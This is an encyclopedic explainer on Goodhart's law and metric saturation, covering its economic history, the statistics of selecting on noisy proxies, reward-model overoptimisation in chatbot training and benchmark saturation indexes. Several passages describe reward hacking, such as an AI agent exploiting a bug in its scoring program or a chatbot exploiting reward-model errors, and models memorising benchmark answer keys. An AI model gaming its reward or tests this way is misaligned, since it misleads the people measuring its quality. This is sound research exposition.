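# Goodhart's law and metric saturation in AI evaluation and product optimisation

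## Goodhart's law and metric saturation: the basic ideas

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they work to raise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated the idea at a conference in 1975 while discussing the money supply. Others have since applied it to school tests, crime figures and university audits. It now comes up often in software and artificial intelligence, where companies choose between product versions or AI models largely by comparing numbers.

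Metric saturation is a different problem that often occurs in the same settings. A metric saturates when the best scores are so close to the top of the scale that nobody can reliably tell them apart. If every pupil gets 98 or 99 out of 100 on a mathematics exam, the exam no longer shows who is best, even though nobody cheated and the pupils know the material.

### From the money supply to a general rule

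In the late 1960s the British authorities capped bank lending directly, while the large banks set their interest rates as a cartel. A 1971 reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both arrangements and left officials to steer lending mainly through interest rates. Economists at the Bank of England, including Goodhart, had equations that related the amount of money in the economy to incomes and interest rates. One of these relationships then failed badly, as Goodhart (2014) recounts in *Competition and Credit Control*. M3, a broad measure of money that included large interest-bearing deposits, grew at an annual rate of almost 30% over six months of 1973, far faster than expected from past experience.

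The equations failed because they left out the gap between the rate banks charged on loans and the rate they paid on deposits, which had stayed constant under the cartel. After the reform, banks competed for deposits and the gap narrowed. At times it turned negative, so a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which increased M3 with little effect on the real economy. One of the official instruments for restraining the banks made this worse by narrowing the gap further. Goodhart had warned colleagues in early 1971 that the reform would distort M3, and had urged them to watch M1, a narrower measure. The Bank softened this advice when it passed it to the Treasury. M1 continued to behave roughly as the equations implied.

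At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He had noticed that central banks in different countries targeted whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relationship with national income, and that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures they had picked. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that a later study of several developed economies supported this, finding that the targeted measure in each behaved differently from the untargeted ones. Critics later used the law against Britain's published monetary targets, but the government announced the first of these in July 1976,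 after Goodhart's remark, according to *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010).

Most people quote the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the growth of auditing in British universities. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's version and claims more. Goodhart said that a relationship between two quantities tends to fail under pressure. Strathern's version leaves out the second quantity and the qualifier "tend to".

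The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view by studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors earned their fees by raising pupils' test scores and taught the children the answers to particular test items. Like Goodhart's law, Campbell's covers the scores' loss of meaning, but it also covers the harm to the teaching. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's talk, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably had the idea first.

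### A help desk and its closed tickets

A hypothetical software company runs a help desk with the *goal* of getting customers' problems solved. Most customers never report back, so the company can't observe this directly. Instead, it records the share of tickets (customers' requests) that staff close within a day. This share is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

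*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or algorithms select or train for a higher proxy score. A manager who glances at the closure rate once a quarter applies very little. A monthly bonus for the team with the highest rate applies a lot. A program that tries thousands of automatic replies and keeps the one that closes the most tickets may apply more still, even if nobody involved wants to cheat.

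The closure rate cannot go above 100%, but its practical limit is lower. Suppose that about 3 tickets in 100 concern faults in other companies' software, which staff cannot fix. If staff work honestly, the highest score the metric can record in practice, its *ceiling*, is about 97%. Suppose also that the three best teams reach 95%, 96% and 97%, each on 200 tickets a month. Two equally good teams with that workload would typically differ by about two percentage points by chance alone, so the order of the three is almost no evidence of which team is better. The metric has reached *saturation*, meaning that the top scores are near the ceiling and can no longer be told apart reliably.

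To find out whether a new automatic reply is better than the old one, the company can run an *A/B test*, in which it assigns incoming customers at random to one reply or the other and compares the ticket closure rates. Because chance alone decides who gets which reply, a clear difference in closure rates almost certainly comes from the reply itself. Randomisation does not show whether the extra closed tickets are also extra solved problems.

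The company might also consider giving the tickets to an AI model. It could test several models on the same 500 old tickets and count each model's correct answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Its score is also a proxy metric, because the company needs a model that can handle next month's tickets, which aren't available yet.

### Four ways for a metric to come apart from its goal

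In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms that had been grouped under that name. In their basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal, G, but can see only a metric, M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when such optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

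In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If M is G plus random error, a very high M usually reflects both real quality and a lucky error, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates will seldom be the best players. This effect applies to every inexact metric, and it probably explains part of what Goodhart saw in 1975. A central bank that picks the measure of money with the steadiest record is picking partly on luck, so it should expect that measure to be less steady in future, even if nobody reacts to the target.

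The *extremal* variant occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range changes at extreme values. In basketball, for example, Manheim notes that very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones, so beyond some point extra height may stop helping and start to hurt. Sometimes the original model of the relationship was too simple, and the error was too small to notice until selection pushed the metric beyond its ordinary range. In other cases the relationship itself changes at a boundary, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. These changes are harder to foresee than regressional error because data from the ordinary range may show no sign of them.

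Both of these can arise just from choosing among existing things. The *causal* variant requires someone to intervene and raise the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that selecting answers for their length produces longer answers that are no better. A simpler example is a teacher who tries to make a class learn more by changing the marks in the register.

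In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different aims undermines the metric. The standard example comes from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history supposed, but it still illustrates the mechanism. On the help desk, the equivalent would be a staff member closing a difficult ticket and asking the customer to open a new one in the morning.

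The line between the causal and adversarial variants depends on whose goal is being considered. A teacher who alters marks is making a causal mistake if the teacher wants the pupils to learn. If a head teacher wants the learning and judges the teacher by the marks, the same act is adversarial. A single case can also involve more than one variant. In the M3 episode, the equations came from years in which the gap between loan and deposit rates had never varied, which is an extremal problem. An official instrument then moved that gap, which is a causal problem. The companies that borrowed in order to deposit were pursuing their own profit and probably gave no thought to M3.

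### Poor, spoiled or out of room

People often apply the term "Goodhart's law" to any metric that has disappointed them. The term can then cover at least three situations, which call for different remedies. The help desk could tell them apart by phoning a random sample of customers a week after their tickets were closed and asking whether the problem had gone away.

If the calls show that teams with high closure rates never solved more problems than the others, even before the bonus, then the closure rate was always a poor proxy. Companies and researchers can easily make this mistake because they use the data that are easiest to collect. Manheim mentions nutrition research that relies on people's own reports of what they eat, which are easy to gather but inaccurate. Removing the incentive does not fix such a metric, and the only remedy is to measure something else.

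Alternatively, closures and solved problems may have risen and fallen together until the company introduced the bonus, after which closures climbed and solved problems stayed level. In that case, optimisation has spoiled a metric that used to work, which is what Goodhart's law describes. The timing is evidence that the bonus caused the change, but not proof. A metric can also become less reliable without any pressure, for instance when the company launches a new product and tickets become harder to resolve in a day.

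The third possibility is that the calls show nearly every customer is satisfied. The metric has then saturated because the task is solved. The high scores are accurate, and closed tickets still correspond to solved problems. However, the company can no longer use the metric to rank its best teams, and it needs a harder measure if it still wants to.

This harmless case is easy to mistake for a spoiled metric, because in both cases a plot of closure rates against solved problems for the top few teams will show no relationship. Optimisation can cause this by making closed tickets a poor sign of solved problems, but it also happens when the task is solved and the leading teams differ too little on either measure. A missing correlation among the leaders is therefore weak evidence of Goodhart's law unless someone also checks how good the leaders really are.

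Saturation and gaming can also lead to each other. If the bonus stays in place after the best teams reach 97%, the only tickets left to close are ones that staff cannot fix, and a team that reports 99% has presumably closed some of them anyway. Once a metric is saturated, teams can raise their scores only by exploiting its flaws. Conversely, if every team learns to close tickets unread, all the scores will end up near the top while the customers' problems remain.

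### How much the law claims

Metrics are still useful despite these problems. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that in the simple regressional model, things that score above the threshold are still better on average than things picked without it. A basketball coach who drafts by height overestimates the players but ends up with a better team than one who drafts at random. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), which criticises managing by numbers, grants that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience and expertise. The fair comparison for a flawed metric is with whatever people would use instead, which is often somebody's unrecorded impression.

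El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which a metric stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur. The British case also fits a conditional reading of the law. M3 broke down because companies could inflate it cheaply by borrowing money and depositing it. This affected M1 much less, because M1 mostly excluded the large deposits involved, and M1 held up through the same reform and boom.

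The other condition is the amount of pressure on the metric. A flawed closure rate may stay informative for years if nobody's bonus depends on it. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of these effects depends on how much power people direct at the proxy, so they consider them especially critical for artificial intelligence, which increases that power.

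## Why choosing the highest score can stop improving the goal

Regressional error makes the winner's score overstate its quality, but this does little harm if the team still gets a better candidate than it would have found by searching less. It is a bigger problem if a longer search for high scores produces a worse winner. Whether this happens depends on the errors in the metric, as a simple model shows.

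Each candidate, such as a product version or a chatbot's answer, has a true value on the goal, G, and an error, ξ (the Greek letter xi). The team sees only the proxy metric M, which is their sum:

M = G + ξ

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σ²_G and σ²_ξ. Independence means that a candidate's true value gives no information about its error. The team wants to know E[G | M = m], the average true value among candidates that score m.

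One way to find it is to look for a fraction k that makes the remainder, G − kM, uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G and M is σ²_G, because an independent error adds nothing to it, and the variance of M is σ²_G + σ²_ξ. The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with M when σ²_G − k(σ²_G + σ²_ξ) = 0. In this model, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. The average true value is then just km:

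E[G | M = m] = m · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ξ)

If the true value and the error each have variance 1, half of any score is real on average. M then has a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 candidates therefore scores about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is real. That is still far better than a random candidate, whose true value averages zero. The best of 10,000 candidates would score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7, so searching a hundred times as many candidates adds less than one point of true value. The same arithmetic applies when a company tries many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best.

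The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all candidates in this example, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that under normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. The correlation among the top scorers can therefore be weak even while stricter selection still yields better candidates on average.

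*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same formula and concludes that if independent, normally distributed noise were a metric's only fault, the goal could never fall on average as the score rose. If an experiment shows such a fall, the metric must have another fault.

### Rare, very large errors

Suppose instead that the metric is exact for 999 of every 1,000 candidates, but a scoring fault gives the other one a bonus. An AI agent that found a bug in its scoring program would be such a candidate. The bonuses range from hundreds of points to millions, while true values still have a standard deviation of 1.

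With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none has a bonus, and the winner's true value averages about 2.3. With 1,000 candidates, that average falls to about 1.2. With 10,000, it is close to zero, which is the average for a candidate picked at random. In a pool that large, several candidates almost certainly have faulty scores, and the one with the largest bonus wins.

Statisticians call errors like these *heavy-tailed*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, a single extreme value usually accounts for almost all of it, whereas with normal quantities both have usually contributed.

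El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak and a strong form of Goodhart's law, which they obtain by varying these tails. They select the top-scoring fraction of candidates and progressively shrink that fraction. In one case, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors follow an exponential distribution. With this distribution, the average amount by which errors exceed a threshold is the same for every threshold. Beyond a certain score, raising the bar therefore leaves the mix of good and bad candidates unchanged, and the goal levels off below its maximum. In this weak form of the law, further selection neither improves the goal nor harms it.

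The strong form appears when the errors follow a power law, which has a much thicker tail. As selection gets stricter, the average true value rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to the level of random choice. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high score threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. Among the candidates that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones, and the correlation between score and goal becomes negative.

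If true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the goal has the thicker tail, exceptional scores mostly come from exceptional candidates. The correlation between score and goal among top candidates then approaches 1, so the metric becomes more reliable as the team selects harder.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. If the overall correlation between metric and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, a team should keep no fewer than roughly the top half of its candidates. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, picking the top 1% worked well at a correlation of only 0.71, so the correlation across ordinary candidates is a poor guide to how selective a team can safely be. The safe limit also depends on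 how the goal is distributed. In one of their examples, where the goal also had a power-law tail, harm appeared only when selecting about one in four million, although the rule would have put the limit near one in 256.

A toy recommender system illustrates the danger. Its designers underestimate how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. Yet of 100,000 algorithms, the one with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539.

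### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the metric's errors are independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. For instance, if a metric overrates confident answers, its errors may be largest for answers that are confident and wrong.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which selection fails without heavy tails because the metric's error depends on the true value. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for candidates whose true value is above 1 or below −1, and for those in between it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value. Even so, a score of 8 almost always comes from a middling candidate with a large positive error, because candidates with a true value of 8 practically don't exist. The paper gives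 the average true value as zero in the limit of very high scores, but it should approach 1, because candidates just below 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score. With either limit, the candidates selected are on average far worse than the best ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and sort the possible outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal itself:

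| Outcome | What happens as selection on the metric becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The metric stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The normal example above is benign under these definitions. "Strong" now has a stricter meaning than in the 2024 work, which required only a negative correlation among top candidates. Independent power-law errors counted as strong under that definition, but they now count as weak because they only bring the goal back to its ordinary average.

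When goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal when the metric exceeds a high threshold m is approximately m · (σ²_G + c) / (σ²_G + σ²_ξ + 2c). This average keeps growing with m as long as the goal varies more than the error, so dependence alone does not make selection harmful. Selection can be harmful only if c is below −σ²_G, in which case the metric and goal are negatively correlated from the start, and a team could see this in ordinary data.

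In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and a power-law error tends to be largest when the goal is low. Stricter selection then pushes the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the models with independent error suggest. In a more extreme example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier work, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal but a thicker tail for worse candidates. Selecting on the metric then makes the goal infinitely bad, and a team that checked only the mean and variance of its errors would not detect the problem.

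### Training against a reward model

Chatbot developers face this problem when they train on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model's score is M, and what people actually want is G.

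The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Measuring G throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. They used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

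They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they had a language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, much as in the example with 100 candidates. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model itself so that high-scoring answers became more likely. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They worked with its square root, d, which is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers.

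The gold score, counted from zero at the start, rose and then fell. These curves fitted it well, with separate constants α and β for each method:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile, the proxy score kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. This is much better evidence than choosing a formula to fit all the results afterwards.

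Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Developers can counter this by collecting fresh ratings and retraining the reward model during optimisation. The researchers calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds should add βd · log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

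The main limitation is that the gold score also came from a model. The experiment measured the gap between two reward models but not the gap between the gold model and people. If human raters reward answers that merely look right, actual quality could peak earlier than in these curves.

Besides rising and then falling, the true reward can improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, according to a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises. An error in the metric can also be harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every candidate's score makes all the scores wrong but does not change the ranking.

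Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution grows the same way with n, and they argue that optimising against a reward model closely resembles picking the largest draw.

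This growth is very slow. If the gain followed the rule exactly, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 would increase it by only about 41%. In the theory, the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit wastes information in the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new chatbot, and they also relied on a synthetic gold score.

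### Staying close to the starting model

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the KL divergence grows, hoping that the reward model will stay accurate if the chatbot stays close to its starting point. In the OpenAI experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

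Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives some answer a reward of one million. A chatbot that produces this answer once in 100,000 responses raises its average reward by 10 while leaving nearly all of its other responses unchanged. With a heavy-tailed reward, such answers are already not vanishingly rare, so making them slightly more common adds very little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that some chatbots can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence and no improvement on the goal, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof does not show that training would find these chatbots. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty lets performance on the goal rise without limit.

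They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. When another chatbot wrote the answers, the rewards were approximately normal. For random strings of text, the results for one of the models were less clear. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high reward. If a chatbot used the highest-reward text they found in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence would be about 13, more than from picking the best of 60,000 answers, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.03. This is fairly good evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models, though no search can cover all possible text.

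The OpenAI experiments found plenty of over-optimisation, even though errors that are light-tailed and independent of the goal should prevent it. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are not independent of the goal. Answers that exploit a reward model's errors may have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

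### Stopping before the fall

Performance on the goal can also fall without any random error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves through. Each world had a true reward and several proxy rewards that differed from it to varying degrees. They trained agents on the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward had dropped below its highest point by the end of training. That figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for commercial systems.

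The paper's explanation is geometric. A walker in a walled field wants to get as far north-east as possible but has been told to go as far east as possible. Walking east serves both aims until the walker reaches a wall that runs mostly south and slightly east. Following the wall still takes the walker further east, but it leads away from the north-east. In the simulated worlds, east is the proxy, north-east is the true reward, and the walls are the limits on what an agent can do. A larger angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a wrong turn at a wall more likely.

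This suggests a rule for *early stopping*, which means ending the optimisation before the true reward starts to fall. A team sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, then stops training once the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold based on that limit. If the limit is correct, the rule provably prevents a drop in the true reward, and it did so in every experiment.

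However, the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is deliberately pessimistic. It stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the assumed angle would begin to fall, even though most of the possible true rewards would still be rising. About four in five runs had no drop to prevent, so the rule is worth using mainly where a drop would do serious harm, as Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge. A team that sets the angle too low loses the guarantee.

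### What a team can check

The outcome depends mainly on how thick the errors' tail is compared with the goal's, and on whether large errors tend to fall on bad candidates. A team can easily study the distribution of M because it has all the scores. To study the errors, it must also measure G for some candidates, for instance by having experts assess them carefully.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. In the example with one faulty score per 1,000 candidates, a team that checked 200 random candidates would have an 82% chance of missing every fault. If it instead searched 10,000 candidates and checked only the highest scorer, it would almost certainly find a fault. Measuring the goal among the highest scorers is therefore more informative, but the team can detect the problem this way only after the search has reached it.

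Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They reason that people cannot specify mathematically what they want from a general-purpose AI system, so the distribution of the errors is unknowable too. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for such systems and call for a limit on how far developers optimise them. The claim about prediction is convincing, since even the early-stopping rule needs an estimate of how far the proxy is from the goal. The claim about the default is weaker because it relies on the tail results, and the evidence from open reward models points to light tails. People can also judge individual answers without a formula for what they want, so a team may be able to detect a fall that it could not predict.

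A reward model's accuracy on comparisons it has not seen before can be a misleading guide to its usefulness in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested reward models that compare two stories and give a verdict in text. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only the answer. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories, but the answer-only judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons when used to train story-writing models. Within a single judge's training, a version with 79.2% accuracy was also more useful than a later version with 82.3%. The researchers had trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them.

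The experiment also complicates OpenAI's earlier finding that larger language models peaked at almost the same distance as smaller ones. With a reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter writing model peaked at around step 320 of training, while an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130. A stopping point that works for one model may therefore come too late for a larger one.

The gold model in this study was trained on votes on Reddit stories, and its ratings may also have diverged from human taste. In one setting, at the best-rated stage of training with an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare the two groups' best stories, and it chose the answer-only group's story in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would produce.

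## What happens when scores reach the top of the scale

In the reward-model experiments, the proxy score could keep rising as long as training went on, but many other metrics have a hard limit. No model can answer more than 100% of a benchmark's questions, and no freelancer on an online marketplace can average more than five stars. As scores approach such a limit, they carry less information, even if nobody games them.

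### Why high scores carry less information

If a new AI model cuts the error rate on a benchmark from 40% to 20%, the score rises by 20 points. A later model that cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% also halves the errors, but the score rises by only one point.

Chance variation also shrinks near the top, but more slowly. If a model answers a fraction s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is about √(s(1 − s)/n). The squared standard error of the gap between two models is the sum of their squared standard errors. The 20-point gain is ten times its standard error, while the one-point gain is less than twice its standard error. The benchmark would need nearly 30,000 questions for the later improvement to stand out as clearly as the earlier one.

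Flawed questions also matter more near the top. If 3% of the questions have a wrong answer key and a model is marked wrong on all of them, they account for a tenth of its apparent mistakes when it scores 70% and three-fifths when it scores 95%. That rate is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets, using an algorithm to find suspicious labels and people to check them.

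A model could score above 97% on such a benchmark only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key. It might have memorised them because of *contamination*, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that had memorised the key's answers to ten faulty questions would gain one point, the same as if it had cut its real error rate from 2% to 1%. Models can also learn mistakes that follow a pattern. In the 2021 study, larger image-recognition models reproduced systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones did.

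Correcting the labels in that study did not change the ranking of the models, but in other cases it can. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers 16 AI agents that translate ordinary questions into database queries. After the researchers corrected part of a benchmark called BIRD, the agents moved five places on average, and one rose from 14th to fifth.

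Labelling errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some errors to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. People who built later benchmarks reused the questions and assumed the original answers were correct. Other questions had no single best answer. Such questions may be harmless in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples, but they are a poor basis for ranking models.

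Bad labels do not, however, explain every remaining failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of 15 saturated benchmarks so that a perfect score became possible, and found that models still made genuine mistakes. For a company that needs a model to get simple tasks right every time, these mistakes may matter more than the ability to solve harder problems.

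### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a way to measure how far a benchmark has lost its power to separate the best models. Their index needs only the number of questions, n, and two scores from a public leaderboard:

1. Take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, as fractions.
2. Replace n with a smaller *effective sample size*, n_eff = n^0.5, which is its square root.
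3. Calculate the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff].
4. Divide the gap by this standard error to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

The saturation measure S is close to 1 when the top five scores are close together relative to the estimated uncertainty, and it falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation "very high" from 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below 0.01.

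For example, suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective sample size is about 31.6, so the standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.0900) / 31.6], or about 0.072. Dividing the gap of 0.02 by the standard error gives an R of about 0.28. The resulting S is about 0.93, which counts as very high saturation.

Using all 1,000 questions instead of an effective sample size of 31.6 reduces the standard error to about 0.013. R rises to 1.56 and S drops to about 0.09, so the same benchmark now has low saturation. In general, R² is proportional to the effective sample size, so switching to the full n raises S to the power √n.

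Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of n because the benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would rarely count as saturated. They describe the choice as a balanced trade-off, and it does not follow from a theory of how much the scores vary.

If the top five models were equally good and each scored at about this level on its own random set of 1,000 questions, the first and fifth would typically end up about 2.1 points apart by chance. A two-point gap is therefore no evidence that the models differ, and "very high" is the more sensible of the two verdicts.

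With larger gaps, however, the default can overstate saturation. On a benchmark of this size and difficulty, it labels saturation "high" for any gap up to about 4.3 points (or "very high" if the gap is small enough). Five equally good models would end up that far apart less than 1% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably even smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Comparing them question by question would show differences that aren't visible in leaderboard totals.

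Akhtar and colleagues give five worked cases, shown below. The last column applies their formula to the same data with the full n.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S, default | S, full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
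| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The top five scores on MATH-500 ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, so labelling its saturation "low" would be absurd. The cutoffs between labels make sense only with a setting close to the default. But the default also labels LiveCodeBench highly saturated, although the gap between its top scores is almost three times the ordinary standard error.

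The paper's sensitivity table shows how much the labels depend on these settings. When the researchers used the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. When they ignored the number of questions, 23.3% did, and when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label, but with the full n, three of the five in the table above move further. The index is therefore better at ranking benchmarks by how crowded their top scores are than at deciding how many are saturated.

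### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from model reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and they added others to cover more languages and formats. With the default settings, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

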